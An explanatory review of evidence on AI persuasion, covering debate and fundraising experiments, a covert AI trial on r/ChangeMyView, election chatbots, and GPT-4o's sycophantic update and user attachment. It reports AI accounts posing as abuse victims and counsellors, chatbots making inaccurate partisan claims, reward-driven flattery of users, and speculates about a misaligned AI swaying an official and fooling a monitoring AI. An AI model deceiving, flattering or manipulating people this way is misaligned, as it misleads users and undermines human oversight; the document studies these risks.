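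With the same time and space as the debaters, the AI did no better than they did, which weakens the idea that it had superhuman insight into people. But it had still equalled some of the best debaters in the world after they had spent weeks preparing and had studied its methods. Outside an experiment, people would not normally delay its replies.

The source of the advantage suggests that it might be smaller in spoken conversation. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, one of the AI's usual messages would take about two minutes to read aloud, and few people would listen to a telephone caller who answered every remark at that length. In a phone call or a short meeting, an AI might have to compete on nearly equal terms with a well-prepared human. The human persuaders might also do better in speech, since canvassers usually talk to people in person. Hackenburg and colleagues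 cite research in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive than text, but that research used recorded video rather than live conversation.

### Is it the number of facts?

The researchers think the AI won because it could fit more information into a conversation. By their automated count, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation. The restricted AI made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, with the number measured on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling counts the same. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

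Participants' own ratings are consistent with this. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7 points. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes more direct evidence from related experiments on voters, in which chatbots instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive.

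The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation to the debaters' total, an increase of 54%, so they must have gone from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and still only tied with them. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, then the expected lead of one side over the other is

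lead = *b* × ln(claims by one side / claims by the other)

Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its effect by 4.2 points, which makes *b* about 3.7. The restricted AI should therefore have beaten the coached debaters by

3.7 × ln(12 / 4.6) ≈ 3.6 points.

Calculating *b* from the AI's original lead over the debaters gives a smaller prediction, about 1.8 points, but even that is slightly outside the margin of error around the tie. The debaters seem to have either persuaded people more with each fact than the AI did, or persuaded them in ways that a count of facts misses. For example, a debater can show that an opponent's position is inconsistent without stating any checkable facts.

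The restriction changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims in them. A long, quick reply full of figures may impress people even if they don't take in the figures. Hölbling and colleagues summarise a standard psychological theory that people examine arguments closely if they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as the credibility of the source. Someone paid a few pounds to discuss the two-child benefit cap may well rely on cues.

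The distinction affects whether the AI was persuading people or manipulating them. Most of what it did in these experiments looks like persuasion, which *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) ties to reasons that people can inspect and reject. But no one can inspect 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and people who accept most of them are trusting the speaker. Mercier would say that they can still judge whether the claims are plausible. That gives them some protection against absurd claims, but much less against a plausible statistic that is wrong.

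### Arguing back less

People may also resist a machine's arguments less than another person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but Tomaino and a colleague told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. Those who believed they were talking to an AI used "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own view and were more likely to be persuaded.

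Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in arguing with something whose position they thought was fixed. Arguing strengthens people's beliefs by making them come up with reasons for them, so those who didn't argue were easier to persuade. The advantage of the AI label shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, or asked them to try to persuade it. The advantage disappeared when participants could only read a message, not reply.

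This comes close to the test Maynard's hypothesis called for, since people were less resistant to a machine than to a supposed person who wrote the same way. However, Maynard thought fluency and apparent disinterest would make people less guarded, whereas here the messages were equally fluent in both groups and people's beliefs about AI made the difference. Those beliefs could change as people get used to chatbots that give way easily.

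Other evidence is less clear. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan experiment with 482 American adults. People who read an AI's objections to their choice in a personal dilemma did not become significantly less confident in it, but they rated the AI as more machine-like and were less interested in consulting it again. They received a single response to a question such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, where many people may doubt that a machine has anything to teach them. Tomaino's participants had a conversation about something that mattered much less to them.

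His finding also complicates the result for the restricted AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a machine, but a 294-word reply that arrives in under a second is a strong clue. When the AI wrote short, slow messages, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like. Some may have argued back because they thought they were talking to a person, which would have made the AI less persuasive even if it had presented just as many facts.

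### Pence for Save the Children

Persuading people to give money is harder than changing their stated opinions about a policy. Hackenburg and colleagues had learned from earlier work that the information-heavy conversations that change opinions most are less effective at prompting political action, so in their fourth experiment they gave the AI different instructions and measured donations.

The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose canvassing team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor. Participants talked by text to one of 18 canvassers from the firm or to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus they had received for taking part.

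In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, people who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.4 pence more than a control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more. The researchers called the AI "nearly 3x" as effective (the ratio is about 2.7), and changed this to "more than 3x" in their revised version of November 2026. Both figures are unreliable because they come from dividing by the canvassers' effect, which had a margin of error from zero to 12.8 pence in the first version. The difference of 10.8 pence between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain, with a margin of error from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

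The sums donated were tiny. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost the researchers about £23, so the experiment measured skill and could never have covered its costs. But the participants were giving up real money, and the AI beat professionals who had raised funds for the same charity. This is evidence against the view that AI can only change answers on a questionnaire.

### From opinions to money and decisions

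AI has now been shown to persuade people better than skilled humans do in short text conversations about policy and small gifts to charity. Bengio and colleagues did not have this evidence in 2024, so critics were right that they had assumed the skill, but the assumption has turned out to be correct for this kind of persuasion.

Critics also doubted that skill at persuasion would be enough to gain control of money and decisions, and the experiments hardly address this half of the objection. An accountant who becomes 13 points more favourable to a payment still has to get a second person to sign for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about people acting against their own interests is also still untested. People don't harm themselves by changing their minds about the Parthenon Marbles, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is barely a sacrifice.

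Each participant also heard from only one side in a conversation. The researchers measured how far the AI and the debaters each moved different people, and never had them argue against each other in front of the same listener. Officials and executives facing an important decision usually also hear from someone who wants the opposite outcome. A debater with 54 words might do quite well by pointing out that two of the AI's 37 claims were false.

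The AI had no relationship with the people it was persuading, and its influence on them faded. When participants were asked again months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 study lasted better, with 36% to 42% remaining after one month. Fading would be a serious obstacle for an AI that needed loyal supporters, but not for one that only needed someone to sign a document the same day. Repeated contact may not solve the problem. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with ordinary people who had a financial incentive to persuade, and found that the AI's advantage shrank over repeated interactions.

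The researchers also told the AI to persuade and chose what it should argue for, so the results are evidence that AI can persuade people, but not that it would try to without being told. The participants had agreed to talk and were paid for their time, which made them more patient than most people are with a stranger who wants to discuss policy. This is one reason why effects in the laboratory may not carry over to ordinary life.

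Some people do, however, read long messages from an AI as part of their job. Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors of AI systems, who might have to judge a system partly by what it tells them. An auditor has more expertise than the participants in these experiments and more reason to be suspicious, but can't walk away from the conversation and may have to assess far more than 37 claims.

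## Persuasion on Reddit and in elections

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion outside the laboratory, on people who weren't paid to listen. They used a Reddit forum called r/ChangeMyView, whose almost four million users post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Users award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider an opinion they posted. The researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts they ran, without telling the forum's users or moderators.

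### The covert trial on r/ChangeMyView

The researchers described their method in a short anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software picked out new posts that a language model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and assigned each one at random to one of three kinds of reply:

- For generic replies, the models saw only the post.
- For personalised replies, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.
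- For "community aligned" replies, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The software drafted 16 replies to each post, and a language model chose one in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes.

| Who replied | Replies that earned a delta | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
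|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 99th | 98th |
| AI, generic | 17% | 98th | 96th |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 88th | 75th |
| Human users | 2.7% | | |

The regular users had each written at least 30 comments in the year before the trial, and the experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The gap between the personalised and generic replies was well within the margin of error, so the researchers gained little or nothing by profiling people. Personalisation had made little difference in the British experiments of 2025 either.

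The AI often claimed to be someone it was not. The forum's moderators listed examples in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In one comment the AI wrote as a man whom an older woman had abused when he was 15. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, treats such identities as a way of claiming authority. Readers may be less willing to question a stranger's account of their own abuse than to question a statistic.

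The false identities were manipulation, but they are weaker evidence that the AI is inclined to manipulate people because, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, the researchers' instructions allowed it to make up a persona. The researchers also lied to the model that profiled users, telling it that the users had given informed consent and that it did not need to worry about ethics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instruction.

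The moderators learned of the trial only after it had ended, and told the forum in April 2025. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but said the importance of the topic justified it. They added that they had read every comment to make sure none was harmful.

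The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the researchers also switched from the arguments the committee had approved, which were based on people's values, to personalised ones without consulting it again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish.

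### How far to trust the result

No peer-reviewed journal has therefore published the result, and the draft omits much that a reviewer would ask for. In *do not worry about ethical implications*, the political scientist Kevin Munger objects most strongly to how the researchers handled deleted posts. Their accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded every post that was later deleted, which left 478. An author who found all the replies unconvincing may have been more likely to delete the post than one who had just awarded a delta. Excluding deleted posts would then have removed mostly failed attempts at persuasion. Munger thinks this could explain the entire effect.

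The deletions may well have exaggerated the AI's lead, but they probably didn't create it. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI earned deltas on roughly 70 of the 478 remaining posts. Even if it had failed on all 583 posts that the researchers discarded, its success rate would have been 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives raw totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%, although many of those comments were probably follow-ups in the same discussion.

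The comparison with humans has other weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but they didn't randomly assign them to either an AI or a human. Their software had first filtered out posts that depended on recent events. Many human comments are quick remarks made with little effort, whereas each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. Munger complains that the comparison controls for neither effort nor truthfulness. The AI could pose as a trauma counsellor in one discussion and a hospital patient in the next, which an honest user can't do.

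Alpert and Adams (2025) add in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that some of the users who awarded deltas may themselves have been bots. A delta is also a modest achievement, because users who award one have asked strangers to argue with them and may have changed their minds on only one point. The researchers did not ask them about it later.

According to the draft, the AI was close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk. Even if the percentiles are right, they don't support this, because a few human users did better than the AI and nobody considers those users an existential risk.

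Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, takes the trial more seriously because it was unethical. An AI system trying to influence people illegitimately would presumably also lie about who it was. Ethical experiments can't include such lies, so they may miss some of what AI can do. Linch compares the trial with a test in which OpenAI asked contractors to rate arguments written for the same forum, where GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. The false identities might explain the difference, but so might the different measures, since the trial counted deltas and OpenAI's test used ratings.

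The trial is better evidence that AI can pass for human in a forum full of people practised at arguing. According to the draft, no user raised the concern that AI had written the accounts' comments. Reddit itself did better than its users, removing 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, although Alpert and Adams say the order of events is unclear. After the moderators' announcement, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. If they don't, covert persuaders and honest users will both find it harder to persuade people there.

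### Six minutes with a partisan chatbot

Unlike people on r/ChangeMyView, most voters in the last weeks of an election campaign have not asked to hear the other side, and many have supported the same party for years. David Rand of Cornell University and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections to test whether a chatbot could persuade such voters. *Nature* published the results in December 2025.

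In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris from 0 to 100 and said how likely they were to vote. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the participant's views. In the Canadian experiment, with about 1,500 people, the candidates were Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and in the Polish one, with about 2,100, they were Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

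The conversations lasted about six minutes on average. Chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them and had a larger effect on opponents. As Vanguard reports, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, while opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved up to ten points. When the researchers asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles had switched.

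Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), he put it at perhaps three or four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, so a shift of four points would have shrunk to just over one.

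Chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. Rand thinks the models reproduced a pattern in their training data, because studies have found that right-leaning material online is less accurate on average. If so, an AI can mislead voters without anyone intending it to.

The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, which should have made them wary. This partly answers the worry about laboratory experiments. But the researchers had recruited them through websites where people do small jobs for pay, so they had a reason to stay until the end. Rand also stressed that people don't always vote as they say they will.

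### Real campaigns and real audiences

There is much less evidence about actual votes. American campaigns had their first real chance to use conversational AI in the congressional elections of November 2026. Two weeks later, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that it had worked and found none.

Some campaigns had sent voters text messages from a chatbot that could hold a conversation, but most people who received one ignored it. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three voters in every thousand. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives similar figures from Vector Political, a Democratic firm, which sent over three million texts and got about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 85 texts. A partner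 at the firm was pleased with this, and a campaign that could never have afforded 35,000 conversations with human canvassers may have reason to be.

Tadepalli also looks for an effect of AI-made advertisements on the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on them, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have gained ground late and beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

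This shows little more than that AI advertising did not rescue the Republicans. Advertisements made with AI lack the back-and-forth that made chatbots persuasive in experiments. Polls can also miss by four points for many reasons, such as a wrong guess about who will turn out. Without a comparison group of similar voters who saw no AI material, nobody can tell whether the Republicans would have done even worse without it.

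Governments and their agents have also used AI to influence people abroad. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Its first report rated five operations on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. None scored above 2, which Tadepalli takes to mean that none attracted much of a real audience. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

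In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan mention another case from AI developers' reports, in which accounts linked to China posted divisive messages on both sides of the political spectrum.

They suspect that the main danger comes from scale and coordination, since a network of accounts can make a fringe view look popular even if no single message is very convincing. But this only works if people see the posts, and the operations in OpenAI's first report mostly failed to reach an audience.

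Companies can report only the operations they catch. A clumsy campaign whose accounts mostly reply to each other is easier to find than one whose accounts pass for ordinary people, as the Zurich accounts did on r/ChangeMyView for four months. The reports are therefore good evidence that many operations fail, but not that all of them do.

### Voters who start the conversation

Many more people seek out chatbots than reply to chatbots that campaigns send them. In October 2026, 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots for minor races that the news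 hardly covers.

Asharq Al-Awsat also describes a Yale University study of about 2,500 people in 35 states who used chatbots at least weekly. The researchers let them ask ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini about the Senate elections in their own way, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased, or whether people followed them.

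Recommending the candidate who best fits a voter's views is different from changing those views, but the voter has to trust the chatbot to describe the candidates fairly, and may not know enough about a minor race to notice a mistake. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a user's existing leanings, making the user more confident without teaching them much.

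Marketplace reports that candidates now ask consultants how to improve what chatbots say about them. One candidate for a transport board in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't recognise his election as a real one, so he arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia. This gives a campaign some indirect influence over the chatbot's answers. A chatbot with goals of its own would be in a stronger position than a campaign, because voters would already be coming to it.

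### Why attention is scarce

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, accepts that AI is persuasive but thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Since a chatbot's text costs almost nothing to produce, a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that most of the money goes on reaching people.

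In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon gives further reasons from his work with Sacha Altay. Political views are hard to change, people are sceptical of political messages in general, and those who dislike what a chatbot tells them can discount it or stop using it, as they already do with newspapers. This agrees with Mercier's account of why propaganda usually fails. It also fits the results of the *Nature* study, in which American voters moved less than Canadian and Polish voters, perhaps because almost everyone in the US already had a firm opinion of Trump.

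Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for an experiment and are willing to discuss an issue at length may not hold their views very strongly. Tadepalli also says that participants trust the AI by default, but this applies less to the *Nature* study, because the researchers had warned them what the chatbot was for.

Linch weighs the experiments against the apparent lack of real-world effects and rates current AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median human and the median professional. The rating covers attracting attention, building relationships and shaping what large groups believe, as well as winning an argument with someone who has agreed to listen. This is compatible with the finding of Hackenburg and colleagues that AI beat elite debaters, because a system could be excellent at winning such arguments and poor at the rest. Linch is only moderately confident, and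 thinks that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

### Capability that nobody has used yet

One reply to the sceptics is that campaigns have hardly begun to use the kind of AI persuasion tested in the experiments. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns still seemed to be experimenting. Campaigns also restrict their chatbots. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos.ai supplies them, said that its chatbots discuss only material the campaign has loaded, such as speeches and press releases. This reduces the risk of an embarrassing mistake, but it may also remove much of the advantage that AI had in the laboratory, where it could draw on far more facts.

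Another reply is that the experiments may understate what AI can do. Researchers generally have to follow ethical rules and often test models that are a year or more old by the time they publish. Ordinary chatbots also lack the special training that made models more persuasive in the British experiments of 2025. Linch notes that people who run these experiments often say it is hard to bring out a model's full ability.

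Both replies give reasons to expect more AI persuasion later, but neither is evidence that it is working in the world now. The argument would become less credible if it were repeated every year without any effect appearing. But the 2026 campaigns were an early test, so it is too soon to count their weak results heavily against the claim.

### What a persuasive chatbot would do to an electorate

A simple calculation shows how scarce attention limits the effect on a whole electorate, even if the laboratory results are entirely correct. The average shift across all voters is

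shift per conversation × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts.

As an illustration, suppose that a chatbot moves each person it talks to by 10 percentage points, that it reaches 2% of voters, and that 40% of the effect is left on election day. The average shift is then

10 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.08 percentage points.

With figures closer to those from the American experiment (a four-point shift, a third of which lasts), the result is about 0.03 points. If the other side has an equally good chatbot that reaches 1.5% of voters, the first side's original gain of 0.08 points falls to 0.02.

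These figures are points on a preference scale, not votes. For a rough estimate of votes, suppose that one in 25 people reached switches sides, as in the American experiment, and that 40% of those stay switched. Out of a million voters, the chatbot reaches 20,000, of whom 800 switch and 320 still vote differently on election day. Each of the 320 takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between the candidates changes by 640 votes. This would matter only in an extremely close election.

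The polls missed by four points in 2026, so nobody could have seen such an effect in them. They would therefore show no visible swing whether or not the laboratory results hold in ordinary life. The lack of a swing counts against the idea that AI is already moving electorates, but it is little evidence of how AI affects a person who does listen to it.

Reach is also the number most likely to change. If all the voters who consulted chatbots in 2026, about 8% of adults, had used systems that favoured the same candidate as strongly as the researchers' chatbots did, the average shift would have been

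10 × 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.32 percentage points.

No study has shown that the popular chatbots do anything like this. OpenAI told NPR that it monitors its models for bias to keep their answers politically neutral. But a secret preference in one widely used assistant could have more effect than thousands of fake accounts, and rival campaigns could not easily counter it because they might not know it existed.

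### One official instead of an electorate

The calculation gives small results mainly because it averages the effect over millions of people who never talked to the chatbot. An attempt to sway one official involves no such averaging. Suppose a minister has to choose between two suppliers by Friday and reads a long briefing from an AI system on Thursday evening. The briefing reaches its whole audience, and hardly any of its effect has time to fade. The 10-point shift that shrank to 0.08 points across an electorate stays at 10 points for her, 125 times as large.

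A shift of 10 points would change an official's decision if she had leaned 45 to 55 against a supplier, but not if she had leaned 20 to 80. The experimental average can't predict whether any one person would change their decision. An AI that could choose its target would look for an official who was nearly undecided.

Some of the sceptics' other reasons also apply less well to a minister. Most voters have had years to form a view of the main parties, but she may have no view of two suppliers until the briefing arrives. Reading about the subject is also her job, so she can't ignore every document on it. An AI system might still struggle to get a briefing in front of her, unless her department already uses it to prepare them.

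On the other hand, she has protections that a participant in an experiment lacks. Her civil servants can check the briefing, the losing supplier will complain, and she may have to defend the choice in public. She also has much more to lose than someone answering a survey. No experiment with voters or forum users shows how much these differences reduce the effect of a persuasive message.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could get round some of them by also talking to its target's close allies and constituents, and by influencing what she sees on social media. Asking a second AI to argue the other side might not help, because it might be unable to catch the first one's lies. Such an AI would have far more access than any campaign chatbot had in 2026. An AI with less access would have to persuade the minister while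 her staff and the rival supplier were free to tell her that it was wrong.

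## Users' trust in GPT-4o

The chatbots in these experiments and campaigns usually talked with each person for a few minutes. People could use OpenAI's GPT-4o for much longer. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Some people came to treat it as a friend, and when OpenAI removed it in August 2025, their protests helped to bring it back. GPT-4o resembles the companion that Barnes imagined, but there is much better evidence that people bonded with it than that it swayed their opinions.

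### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The release notes mentioned "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive. The new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this eagerness to please "sycophancy". By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

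OpenAI did not intend to make GPT-4o sycophantic. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

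An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has weight *w* and user approval has the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest: 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*)

flattering: 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

When *w* is 0.8, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. When *w* is 0.5, the scores are 6.5 and 7.5. The flattering answer scores higher whenever *w* is below two-thirds, and training then reinforces it even if the model has no plan to win anyone over.

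User approval also affected OpenAI's decision to release the update. A small number of users tried it beforehand and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It had also relied on user preferences in August 2024, when it announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer and conceded in its release notes that it could not say exactly how the answers differed.

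Experimental evidence suggests that flattery increases trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would therefore make it more sycophantic.

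Wanting to use a chatbot again shows much less attachment than grieving for it. The April version was also in general use for only about four days, so it can't be what people missed in August. The versions they had used for months came from a milder form of the same training, and users valued them for other things too, such as help with their writing and a shared history.

### The removal and the protest

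OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and simultaneously withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, with no transition period for individual users. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that users would no longer have to pick a model for each task (*ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*). *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) records the 8 August announcement on Reddit by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

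Altman said OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's traits mattered to people, in a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that a student told him GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". It also analyses 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. These groups overlap, and most posts were in neither.

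Part of the anger was about how OpenAI had behaved. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of friendship or grief. Among the 31 posts that described users being forced or imposed upon, about half appealed to rights. People might have made the same complaint if a company had withdrawn other software they liked, such as a word processor.

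Wu found a similar mixture of reasons in a larger collection of 61,846 posts, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights, though a post could have two reasons. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, so the figures are somewhat uncertain. The study may also not be wholly independent of the movement, because the campaign was citing the same total of posts in May 2026, three months before Wu's preprint.

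### Why OpenAI gave way, and why it later did not

The August reversal is the best evidence in this case for the claim by Bengio and colleagues. An AI system had gained human supporters who changed a decision by the people who controlled it. The decision also had some bearing on safety. Willison notes that only the week before OpenAI put GPT-4o back on sale, it had written that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself. Users might defend a future model just as warmly if it had a more dangerous flaw that they couldn't see.

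Critics can answer that OpenAI restored GPT-4o to protect its business. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some users said they had cancelled, and the company restored the model only to people who paid. It also gave them back o3 and GPT-4.1, which few users regarded as friends. A company can bring back a product without the product having gained any worrying influence over its decisions, as Coca-Cola did in 1985 when it brought back its old recipe less than three months after replacing it.

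There is also no evidence that GPT-4o sought to be saved. Lai and Wu studied users' public posts, not their private conversations with the model, so they couldn't have detected it encouraging anyone to campaign. But its training explains users' attachment without any such encouragement. This is a good reply to the claim that the episode proves scheming, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because a system that people defend is harder to withdraw whether or not it sought their support.

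OpenAI kept control of GPT-4o even after bringing it back. Wu notes that in September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users fifteen days' notice, which was more than they had the first time but still not much. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could still use it inside customised chatbots until 3 April.

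The protest was bigger this time, and posting in Wu's collection peaked around the retirement. Gizmochina's *Over 22,000 sign petition to save GPT-4o as OpenAI retires popular model* (2026) describes further cancellations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions. In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community was still asking OpenAI, in *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), to restore the model or sell access to it as an extra, but OpenAI did neither.

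Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months and had a longer effect on later models. OpenAI says that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality, and that users can now adjust how warm ChatGPT is. The traits that people had grown fond of could therefore outlast GPT-4o, again without any effort on the model's part, and without anything sinister in OpenAI giving its customers what they asked for.

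### How many people were attached?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about a million people, based on Willison's August figure of 700 million weekly users. The estimate covers all of ChatGPT when GPT-5 was the default, so it doesn't show how many people were attached to GPT-4o.

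It is also very uncertain, because a search for something rare turns up many false alarms. Suppose that only 0.05% of users were really attached, and that OpenAI's method caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else. It would then flag

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1% × 99.95% ≈ 0.145%

of users, almost exactly the published figure, although fewer than a third of those flagged would be attached. These error rates are invented. The real figure could equally be higher than 0.15%, since somebody can depend on a chatbot for months without ever typing anything that gives it away.

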